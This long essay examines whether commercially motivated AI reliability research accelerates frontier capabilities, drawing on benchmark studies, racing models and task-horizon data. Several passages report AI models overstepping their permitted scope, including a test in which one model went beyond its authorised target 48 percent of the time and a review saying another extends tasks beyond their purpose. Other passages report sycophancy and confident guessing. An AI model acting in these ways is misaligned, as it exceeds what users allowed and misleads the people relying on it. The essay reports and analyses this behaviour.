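# Does commercially driven reliability research speed up frontier AI capabilities?

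## What does the question ask, and what would count as an answer?

AI companies spend money and staff time on reliability research, which aims to make their models less likely to invent facts, treat identical requests differently, or damage a customer's records when something goes wrong. They have an obvious commercial motive, since businesses don't give important tasks to systems that fail without warning. It is much less clear how this research affects the speed at which the most capable models are replaced by better ones. People in the field have variously said that it slows this progress, speeds it up, or has no effect.

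A retailer might use an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf using software tools. The agent can already read a complaint, look up the order and work out what the customer is owed, but it gets the sum wrong once in a few hundred cases, so a human approves every payment. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* similarly advises businesses to keep human oversight of large refunds and order cancellations "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". Real cases support this caution. Fortune reported that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist, and a tribunal awarded one passenger C$650.88, according to *AI Gone Wild*, a newsletter from the law firm Manatt. The sum was trivial for an airline, but nobody can say beforehand how many such promises a chatbot will make.

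Now suppose the AI company behind the retailer's agent fixes the payment errors. The retailer drops the human check and sends the agent ten times as many cases. The AI company earns more, and some of the money may pay for its next model. The training that removed the errors may also have improved the model at other tasks, and the company's own researchers may begin to trust the same agent with experiments. But the engineers spent half a year on refunds instead of the next model, and the company may have delayed a release until the errors were gone. Whether the fix speeds up or slows down AI progress depends on the sizes of these effects.

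### Capability, reliability and safety work

Capability is what a model can do at its best, and researchers usually measure it by the success rate on hard tasks. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a model does what it can do, and how limited the harm is when it fails. The two are hard to tell apart in the data. If an agent gets nine refunds in ten right and then, after a fix, all ten, it has become more reliable, but a benchmark that measures average success will show a gain in capability.

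Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow from aviation, nuclear power and car engineering to split reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency: the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. An agent that approves a refund request on three runs and refuses the same request on two more lacks it.
- Robustness: performance holds up under changes that ought not to matter. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should lead to the same result.
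- Predictability: the agent's stated confidence tells the user when to expect failure. Of the jobs on which it reports 80 percent confidence, it should get about 80 percent right.
- Bounded harm: failures stay small. Sorting a list of orders wrongly is a nuisance, while deleting the orders from the database can be a disaster.

Rabanser and colleagues call bounded harm "safety" and leave it out of their overall score, because an average would hide catastrophic failures in an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time. In their simulated customer-service test, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, so the retailer's worry is plausible. How much reliability a job needs also depends on who checks the output. An agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten can still help a clerk who checks its work, but it can be a bad replacement for that clerk.

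Reliability research is work meant to make models fail less often, less badly or more predictably, whatever its motive. It is part of safety work, which covers everything people do to reduce harm from AI, including tests for dangerous abilities, training models to refuse certain requests, and limits on release. Usage varies. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) grouped 105 research areas under reliability and security and asked 53 specialists to rate them. Six of the ten most promising areas concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities, which a retailer has little reason to pay for. When safety work of any kind advances capability without aiming to, the advance is a capability side effect. The textbook term, as in AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities*, is "capabilities externality".

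"Commercially driven" describes a motive. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists three incentives for companies to do safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. All three can raise profits, though usefulness ties the work most closely to customers. A fair test is whether a company would pay for the work because it expected a profit, even if nobody there worried about catastrophe. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put 39 percent under better use of human feedback, which also makes chatbots more helpful, and none under the control of AI systems that might work against their developers. The counts are old and omit unpublished work, but they fit the idea that companies do the most safety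 research where safety and usefulness overlap. Delaney and colleagues also see no clear boundary between safety research and capability research.

### How developers build a model, and where the chips go

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the model acquires broad knowledge from billions or trillions of examples of text, images and other material. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Fine-tuning is further training on selected material, such as records of well-handled complaints. In reinforcement learning, the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward can come from people's preferences, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of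 code passes its tests.

Much reliability work happens after pretraining, and capability work increasingly does too. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025, more of the improvement in capabilities has come from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. Reliability and capability researchers often use the same methods.

They also draw on the same compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a lab's compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research, with shares that add up to one. In Gan's scenario, capability research gets 50 percent, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. These values are assumed and describe no actual company. The constraint is real, though, because a chip handling a retailer's refunds cannot train the next model at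 the same time.

### Three rival claims

On the neutral view, reliability work changes how a model behaves but not what it can do, so it doesn't affect the pace of AI. This view is convenient for researchers who would like to work at an AI company without adding to a race, and for the company that recruits them. It also lets a company present ordinary product improvement as a public service. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean passing off general improvements in capability as progress on safety.

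On the decelerating view, reliability research slows capabilities because it takes up staff and chips and postpones launches. Companies that oppose regulation have reason to favor this view because they can cite the delay as a harm, and campaigners for slower development because they can cite it as a benefit. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on the law of chatbots, addresses one form of the companies' argument, that liability for what a chatbot promises will make firms put off adopting the technology. The article replies that liability pushes firms to make their chatbots more accurate. If both claims are right, the same legal rule slows adoption today and creates demand for the reliability work that could widen it later.

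According to the accelerating view, unreliability keeps customers away, and customers' money pays for progress. Bengio and colleagues assert the first part outright, saying that systems have become more reliable since January 2025 and "as a result" have seen far more commercial deployment. Models also became more capable over that period, so this judgement cannot show by itself whether reliability or capability attracted the customers. Vendors and their investors benefit from this claim, as do critics who think that safety teams inside AI companies speed up the race they hope to restrain.

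### Adding up the effects

The three claims become comparable once they share a unit, and time is a convenient one. By how many months does the frontier, the set of the most capable models in existence, reach a given level of capability earlier or later because of the work? The sum has five terms:

*net effect on pace = direct technical gain + gain through revenue + gain through automated research − resources diverted − releases delayed*

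Each term is a difference from what would have happened without the work. The neutral claim is true only if the terms are close to zero or cancel out. The other two claims are about which side is larger.

Gan's scenario gives a feel for one of the costs. In it, AI goes from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months. Moving one percentage point of compute out of capability research lengthens that period by 0.11 months, or about three days. Halving the research share, from 50 to 25 percent, lengthens it only to 22.1 months, because the lab's stock of chips keeps growing and a slower lab reaches each later stage with more of them. Behind these figures is a simple rule:

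*pace = research productivity × (research share × total compute)^ε*

The exponent ε is the research elasticity, the percentage rise in pace from one percent more research compute. Gan assumes it is 0.5, so quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

Under this rule, pace depends on the research share multiplied by total compute, so a lab that cuts the share from 50 to 49 percent breaks even if its total compute grows by about 2 percent. If reliable refund agents bring in enough money to pay for that growth, the diversion doesn't slow the lab's pace. In Gan's model, total compute grows at a fixed rate however many customers the lab serves, so the model includes the slowdown from the diversion but no gain from revenue.

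Every term can shrink once we account for what would have happened without the work. If a rival would have fixed the same refund errors three months later, the work brought the fix forward by three months, and only the extra sales and experiments that result from that head start count. This correction is especially important for commercially driven research, because profitable work is the kind most likely to have happened anyway. A technical gain also makes the agent more useful and so raises revenue, which means an estimate that counts the same improvement as both a technical gain and a revenue gain will be too high.

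### One firm or the whole field, pace or danger

A gain for one firm may not be a gain for the field. If the retailer moves its refund business from one AI company to another, the second company can buy more chips and the first can buy fewer. But when a company publishes its method, rivals benefit without paying for the research, so the field gains more than the firm does. Slowing one lab also differs from slowing the field. In Gan's scenario, three competing labs get through the whole period in 18 months, and a common rule on research shares would extend that to 69 months. One lab restraining itself would add much less delay, because its rivals would slow down only partly.

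Pace also differs from risk. In Gan's model, the monthly danger of catastrophe depends on how capable the models are, how fast they are advancing and how much safety knowledge has built up. Safety effort can therefore lower the danger while the race goes on. If every lab devotes a quarter of its compute to safety, the probability of catastrophe in the racing scenario falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. In the model, slowing down lowers the danger because labs know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but raises it because they spend more months exposed to that level's dangers.

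Other writers stress that faster progress leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if progress doubles in speed, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of AI systems to help with this work. Automation might make up for some of the lost time, since it could speed up safety research too, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives a reason to expect less help there: safety is harder to measure than capability. A finding that reliability research speeds up AI would therefore not settle whether it makes AI more dangerous, which depends partly on differential progress, the gain in safety relative to capability.

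### What evidence could settle each term

Researchers can test the direct technical gain by giving two copies of one pretrained model the same amount of further training, including the reliability method in only one, and comparing the best that each can do on hard tasks. The amount of training should be equal because more training of almost any sort may help.

The effect through revenue is harder to establish because it involves two links. To show that reliability brings in customers, we need cases where reliability changed while price and capability stayed roughly constant. To show that the customers' money speeds up the next model, we need company accounts that show how much of an extra dollar goes to research compute, and an estimate of how much progress responds to that compute (the research elasticity). For automated research, a trial could randomly assign researchers to either a more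 dependable or a less dependable agent and count the sound experiments they finish.

The resources and time that reliability research takes are documented in internal records of who worked on what, which chips they used, and how long a finished model waited for release. A delayed release may not slow development by the same amount. Developers can deploy a model inside the company first, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so a model that customers cannot yet buy may already be helping to build its successor. The best available evidence of what would have happened without the research is how many groups were working on the same problem and how soon the others solved it.

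Correlations between safety scores and capability scores are much easier to obtain. Ren and colleagues combined chat models' results on a dozen capability tests into a single score, then checked whether models that ranked high on it also ranked high on safety tests. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers treat as a measure of alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7 percent correlation with the capability score and a 79.8 percent correlation with training compute. Larger training runs may therefore have raised both scores, with reliability research contributing nothing to capability. Ren and colleagues compared finished models without altering them, so their results cannot distinguish this explanation from one in which reliability research improved capability.

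A low correlation also would not show that reliability research doesn't speed up capabilities. If every lab adopted a method that raised the capability of all models by the same amount, the frontier would advance, but the ranking of the models and the correlation would not change. Test scores also don't show what customers paid, what agents did inside the labs, or what a rival would have built three months later.

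## Do models become more reliable simply by becoming more capable?

Some aspects of reliability have improved along with capability, but others have barely changed, and larger models are often less consistent than smaller ones. The evidence suggests that reliability neither follows automatically from capability nor is unrelated to it. AI companies would have little reason to research reliability separately if it followed automatically, and such research could hardly change the pace of AI. If the two were unrelated, a company could make its models more reliable without making them more capable, as the neutral view requires.

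### Which safety scores rise with capability

Ren and colleagues built their capability score in 2024 with principal component analysis, a technique for condensing many related measurements into one number. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the results so that every test had the same average and spread. The capability score was the weighted sum of these results that varied most between models. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, and the far smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56. The score accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the chat models' results, because models that did well on one test mostly did well on the others.

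They compared each safety ranking with the capability ranking using Spearman correlation, which is 100 percent for identical rankings and −100 percent for exactly reversed ones. They counted anything below 40 percent as low. The capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 percent on average, so a safety test with a correlation well above that figure ranks models much as another capability test would.

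| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| AdvGLUE | copes with typos and swapped words | 65.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | treats age, gender and racial groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resists prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | −31.4% |
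| Sycophancy | does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests largely tracked capability. On AdvGLUE, the deliberate errors made little difference to this correlation, which was 61.7 percent on the underlying language tasks without them. So in 2024, some of what a customer would call reliability came with scale. More capable models repeated fewer popular myths and handled garbled text better. But they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, which is a bad trait in an agent that checks people's work.

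Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers to leave the problems that larger models will probably solve and to work on those that will persist. The same reasoning implies that some reliability research can have only a limited effect on the pace of AI progress. If a company spends half a year training a model to avoid popular myths, and next year's larger model would have avoided them anyway, the research brings the gain forward by some months at most.

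The models in that comparison are now old, and most of the tests graded single answers to questions. An agent that handles refunds does much the same job thousands of times, so its owner also needs to know how much its behaviour varies.

### Doing the same job twice

Rabanser and colleagues measured this variation in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months, from early 2024 to mid-2026. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a simulated airline, issuing refunds and changing or cancelling bookings. They kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

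Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The researchers set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero where the model allowed it. They also tried five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, and changed the format of the data. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model searched the records for rule violations.

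They calculated outcome consistency from the share of runs that succeed on each task, *p*:

*outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²*

If the agent solves a task four times in five, *p* is 0.8 and (2*p* − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36.

| Successes in five runs | Success rate | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.04 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.36 |
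| 5 | 100% | 1 |

The formula rewards consistency, so an agent that always fails scores the same as one that always succeeds. Consistency is useful in practice because the owner of an agent that always solves the same 60 percent of tasks can route the others to a human. That isn't possible if the agent solves every task 60 percent of the time.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. The consistency formula probably contributes too, because a weak model that fails a hard task five times out of five scores 1, while a stronger model that solves it twice scores 0.04. Some of the apparent inconsistency of larger models may therefore come from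 tasks they are just beginning to solve.

Agents also varied between runs in how they worked, not just in whether they succeeded. They tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. The computing power they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

A study from the UK AI Security Institute gives a more favourable picture. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far more inference compute (computing power used while working on a task) than most tests allow. Their main experiment covered six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026, and they added earlier results from ten models on cybersecurity tasks. They measured reliability as the share of attempts that succeeded, counting only tasks the model had solved in at least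 two independent attempts. By this measure, newer models were more reliable on five of six benchmarks, which covered coding, mathematics, expert knowledge and cybersecurity. The exception was HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. The largest estimated gain was in mathematics, but it is based on only 12 problems.

The two measures can move in opposite directions on the same results. Suppose an older model solves each of four tasks in two out of five runs and always fails the other six. A newer model solves each of eight tasks in four out of five runs and always fails the other two. Reliability in McFadyen's sense doubles from 40 to 80 percent, but outcome consistency falls from 0.62 to 0.49, mainly because there are fewer tasks that the newer model always fails.

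The test conditions differed as well. In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half the attempts they told the model whether each answer was right. On most benchmarks, an attempt counted as a success if any answer was correct. Allowing repeated answers raised performance by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. When they counted only the first or last answer in attempts without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

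A programmer whose software tests every proposed fix can let a model retry until one passes, but a retailer can't let an agent keep issuing refunds until one is correct. Newer models do repeat their successes more often when they can retry, but this ability is close to capability, so its rise with each generation is less surprising. Consistency from one unsupervised run to the next has improved only a little.

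### Knowing when an answer is wrong

An agent that sometimes fails is much easier to use if its stated confidence drops before a failure. That confidence can be poorly calibrated, meaning too high or too low on average, or it can have poor discrimination, meaning it is no higher when the agent is right than when it is wrong. An agent that reports 70 percent confidence on every refund, and gets 70 percent of them right, has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so the retailer still doesn't know which refunds to check.

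Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but agents were still badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than their predecessors. Even on τ-bench, for most models, skipping the tasks in which they had the lowest confidence helped no more than skipping tasks at random.

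Whether calibration improves with capability depends on how researchers measure it. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. An agent that succeeds 60 percent of the time and always reports 60 percent confidence gets 0.24, while one that succeeds 90 percent of the time and always reports 90 percent gets 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, and the second scores better only because it is more accurate. Ren and colleagues found that accuracy on a general-knowledge test had a 95.5 percent correlation with Brier scores but a 20.1 percent correlation with a measure that isolates calibration error.

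This affects the newer results, because Rabanser and colleagues use the Brier score for the predictability third of their overall reliability score, and greater accuracy by itself tends to raise that third. The overall score still improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA, so reliability probably does lag behind capability.

Calibration also depends on how developers train a model after pretraining. In the 2024 comparison, chat models had on average 11.5 percent higher calibration error than base models, which have only been pretrained. Chat training seems to have made the models' confidence less trustworthy.

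Guessing is a simple form of the same problem. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a firm that compares AI models, a model may decline to answer. The firm calculates how often it gives a wrong answer as a share of all the questions it fails to answer correctly. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" describes it better. Results from autumn 2026 show how loosely it is tied to knowledge:

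- Claude Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers, 68 percent. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. That implies a guessing rate of roughly 69 percent.
- Gemini 4 Carbon had a guessing rate of 11 percent. Its net score of 54 was the highest on the board, although its figures imply that it answered only about 59 percent of the questions correctly.
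- Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate, 4 percent.

A low guessing rate alone is not much of an achievement either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. In an earlier edition of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as guessing least, at 1 percent.

Guessing rates can also change abruptly from one release to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a guessing rate of 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51 percent for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only 4 points. Google cut the rate by 38 percentage points between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Drops this large look more like the result of a change in what developers reward than of greater knowledge. On a test that counts only right answers,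 a guess can raise the score but never lower it, so developers who train for such tests will tend to get models that guess.

The firm removed its easiest questions in October, so the 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which dates from September, is not directly comparable with the rates for Claude Fable 5.1 and the Gemini 4 models. Other tests give very different numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent and later that day 2 percent. Part of such a gap between tests can come from the denominator. A model that answers 98 questions out of 100 correctly and guesses wrongly on the other two has an error rate of 2 percent over all questions, but a guessing rate of 100 percent over the questions it did not answer correctly.

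### Rephrased requests, failing tools and broken rules

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divided an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy. An agent that solves 80 percent of tasks as written and 60 percent when reworded scores 0.75. Most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or data changed format, though the researchers say their alterations cover only part of what agents meet in practice. Rewording caused more trouble. Most of the leading models coped with it on τ-bench, where a request can lead to only a few valid actions, but several did much worse on GAIA.

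Recent models broke far fewer of the airline's rules, and the most capable model from each developer had the best record. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, reports a sharper improvement on one fault. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

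OpenAI knew about this fault and had good reason to train against it, so the drop is some evidence that targeted work succeeds. It is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide, because GPT-6 Astra is also more capable and OpenAI designed the test. Fixing one fault may also not fix related ones. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of a later version of the model, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, and often extends a task beyond its original purpose. This is one commentator's reading of early feedback, but it describes a very capable model that people find hard to rely on.

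### Why uneven gains matter

The different aspects of reliability have improved unevenly, though they ought to have improved more or less together if capability alone made models more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues take the progress in calibration and rule-following as a sign that developers trained for these qualities, while consistency and discrimination are either harder to improve or not yet a priority. They say they can't confirm this, because the companies keep their training methods secret. Alternatively, greater capability may improve some aspects more than others. For example, an agent has to understand an airline's refund policy before it can follow it, and a more capable model will understand it better.

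Their data are also limited because they tested each model with only one set of supporting software per benchmark and used only 26 customer-service tasks. They used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge rule violations, and it may have made mistakes. Setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more consistent than they are in practice. Newer models have since overtaken the latest ones in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't show how consistent current frontier models are.

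Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough never to fail would be reliable, since it would be perfectly consistent and could always be certain. But they argue that current models are far from this point on realistic tasks, and that researchers will keep devising harder ones. This argument works for benchmarks but less well for a customer, whose task may stay the same for years. As models improve, their success rate on a task such as processing ordinary refunds should approach 100 percent, and their consistency will rise with it. The remaining errors will be rare, and how much they matter will depend on their size and on whether anyone could have predicted them. An agent that handles 99.7 percent of refunds correctly still needs work if its errors include a million-dollar refund.

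Larger models will therefore not make reliability research unnecessary, at least for now. Correlations between finished models cannot show whether that research also advances capability. The 81.2 percent correlation for TruthfulQA, for example, doesn't mean that a method for removing myths would make a model better at mathematics. GPT-6 Astra improved in both accuracy and restraint, but this doesn't show that one gain caused the other, because OpenAI changed its pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together. Artificial Analysis noted that some other models had guessed less but lost accuracy. This is an example of an alignment tax, the performance a developer gives up to make a model safer.

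Rabanser and colleagues expect reliability testing to speed up the development of models, because developers have to understand where and why agents fail before they can build more capable ones. They did not test this prediction.

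## Does reliability research make models more capable?

Reliability research often makes models more capable, though some kinds of reliability and safety work make them worse at hard tasks. The gains are largest when the work removes errors from long tasks or gives a model a more accurate reward in training. Researchers have tested several methods by comparing similar models with and without each one.

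### Why small gains make long tasks possible

A refund might take an agent ten steps, from opening the complaint to sending the payment. Checking a year of refunds against the bank's records might take several hundred. Suppose the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, its errors are independent (one error makes another neither more nor less likely), and a single error ruins the job. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. To find how many steps the agent can complete with probability *s*, set *p*ⁿ equal to *s* and take logarithms:

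*n × ln(p) = ln(s), so n = ln(s) / ln(p)*

If *s* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.99, *n* is −0.693 divided by −0.01005, or about 69 steps. If *p* rises to 0.999, *n* rises to about 693.

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

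When *p* is close to 1, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of job a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. Raising *p* from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point to a single-step test score but makes jobs ten times as long feasible.

It is debatable whether a fall in errors per step is a gain in capability. An agent with 99 percent accuracy per step can already finish a 693-step job, but only about once in 1,060 attempts. A developer with enough computing power and a perfect way to recognise the successful attempt could therefore get the job done without making the agent more reliable. This would not work for tasks such as issuing refunds, where failed attempts do damage. Capability is usually measured by success on hard tasks, so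 fewer errors per step will count as a capability gain even if no single step has become easier for the model.

The last column of the table applies to a cautious customer. At 99.9 percent accuracy per step, an agent has a 99 percent chance of completing ten steps without an error, which is about enough to process one refund. A model that looks impressive in a research demonstration may therefore still be unsuitable for unsupervised work.

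### When one error leads to another

Real agents can do better or worse than the formula predicts. Some do better because they notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent fixes a share *c* of its errors, its effective error rate falls from (1 − *p*) to roughly (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). An agent that is right 99 percent of the time and fixes nine in ten of its errors will get about as far as one that is right 99.9 percent of the time and never corrects itself.

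Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a very simple task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The researchers supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so a wrong total meant the model had failed to carry out the instructions.

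All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95 percent per step would produce the same result. The model started above that level, so it must have become less accurate as it went along.

To find out why, the researchers edited the record of the conversation, replacing the model's earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Greater size solved the problem of long conversations but not the effect of earlier mistakes. Models with over 200 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) were nearly perfect after an error-free record but got worse when the record contained mistakes.

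Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not have the fault. Qwen3's reasoning versions stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the existing pattern. The models may instead ignore earlier turns because the record omits their earlier reasoning. Asking ordinary models to check their own answers helped only partly.

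DeepSeek-V3 could not do four steps in one turn when it had to answer directly, while R1, its reasoning version, did more than 100. The researchers also measured the longest sum that each leading model could complete at least 80 percent of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, these lengths would imply an accuracy per step of about 99.99 percent for GPT-5 and about 99.81 percent for Gemini, so a gap of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for an 18-fold difference in length.

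Adding numbers is much simpler than most work, and these models date from 2025. The researchers say improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs. But they found that earlier errors also led to later ones in more realistic tests, including GAIA.

### How long are the tasks that models can finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Most of its tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For each model, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. The model's 50 percent and 80 percent time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those chances of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that a horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents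 usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper attributed this mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. This fits the step formula, but the researchers observed a trend across different models and did not vary reliability alone.

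Horizons have since grown faster:

- GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to METR figures in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*.
- Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours at 50 percent in early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks that long. METR's first estimates, before a correction, were 14.5 hours at 50 percent and about one hour at 80 percent.
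- GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. He credits these figures to The Information and does not say which success rate the week refers to.

The latest figures follow a METR update that added much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its previous task set.

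The 80 percent horizons are shorter, relative to the 50 percent horizons, than they would be if slips at random steps caused all the failures. Under the step formula, the 80 percent horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32 percent, of the 50 percent horizon, however accurate the model is. It was 18 percent for GPT-5 and, on METR's first estimates, about 7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. To get four successes in five instead of one in two, a customer had to give Claude tasks about a fourteenth as long.

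Differences between tasks of the same length are a likely reason. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50 percent chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3 percent of tasks. If GPT-5 had always solved the tasks it sometimes solved, its success rate on tasks near its horizon would have risen from about half to about two thirds. It lacked the skill or knowledge to solve the remaining third.

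In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found another departure from the formula in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising an AI system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

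METR's time horizon trend is more robust than its individual time horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with more uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

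It is unclear how much of the growth carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated 80 percent horizons from benchmark scores and compared them with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. By his numbers, models used inside these companies reached 80 percent success only on tasks of up to roughly 10 minutes. Naam takes this as a sign that benchmarks exaggerate, and the messiness of real work probably explains part of the gap. But impossible requests can also sharply lower an 80 percent horizon. If nobody could do a fifth of the jobs employees hand over, even a perfect agent would barely reach 80 percent.

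METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, the figure cautious customers would most want. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. METR expects the trend at 99 percent to resemble those at 50 and 80 percent. By contrast, Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

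### Better checkers and graders

Developers can reduce errors by improving the feedback a model receives in training. Reliability research and capability research are especially hard to separate here, because training on inaccurate feedback makes a model both less trustworthy and less skilled.

Checkers that assess each step of a model's reasoning are an early example. A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, and rewarding only the answer reinforces that reasoning too. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in solutions to mathematics problems. They trained one checker on these judgements and another only on whether the final answer was right. Each checker then picked one of 1,860 solutions to each problem. The step checker's choices were correct 78.2 percent of the time, compared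 with 72.4 percent for the answer checker and 69.6 percent for a majority vote.

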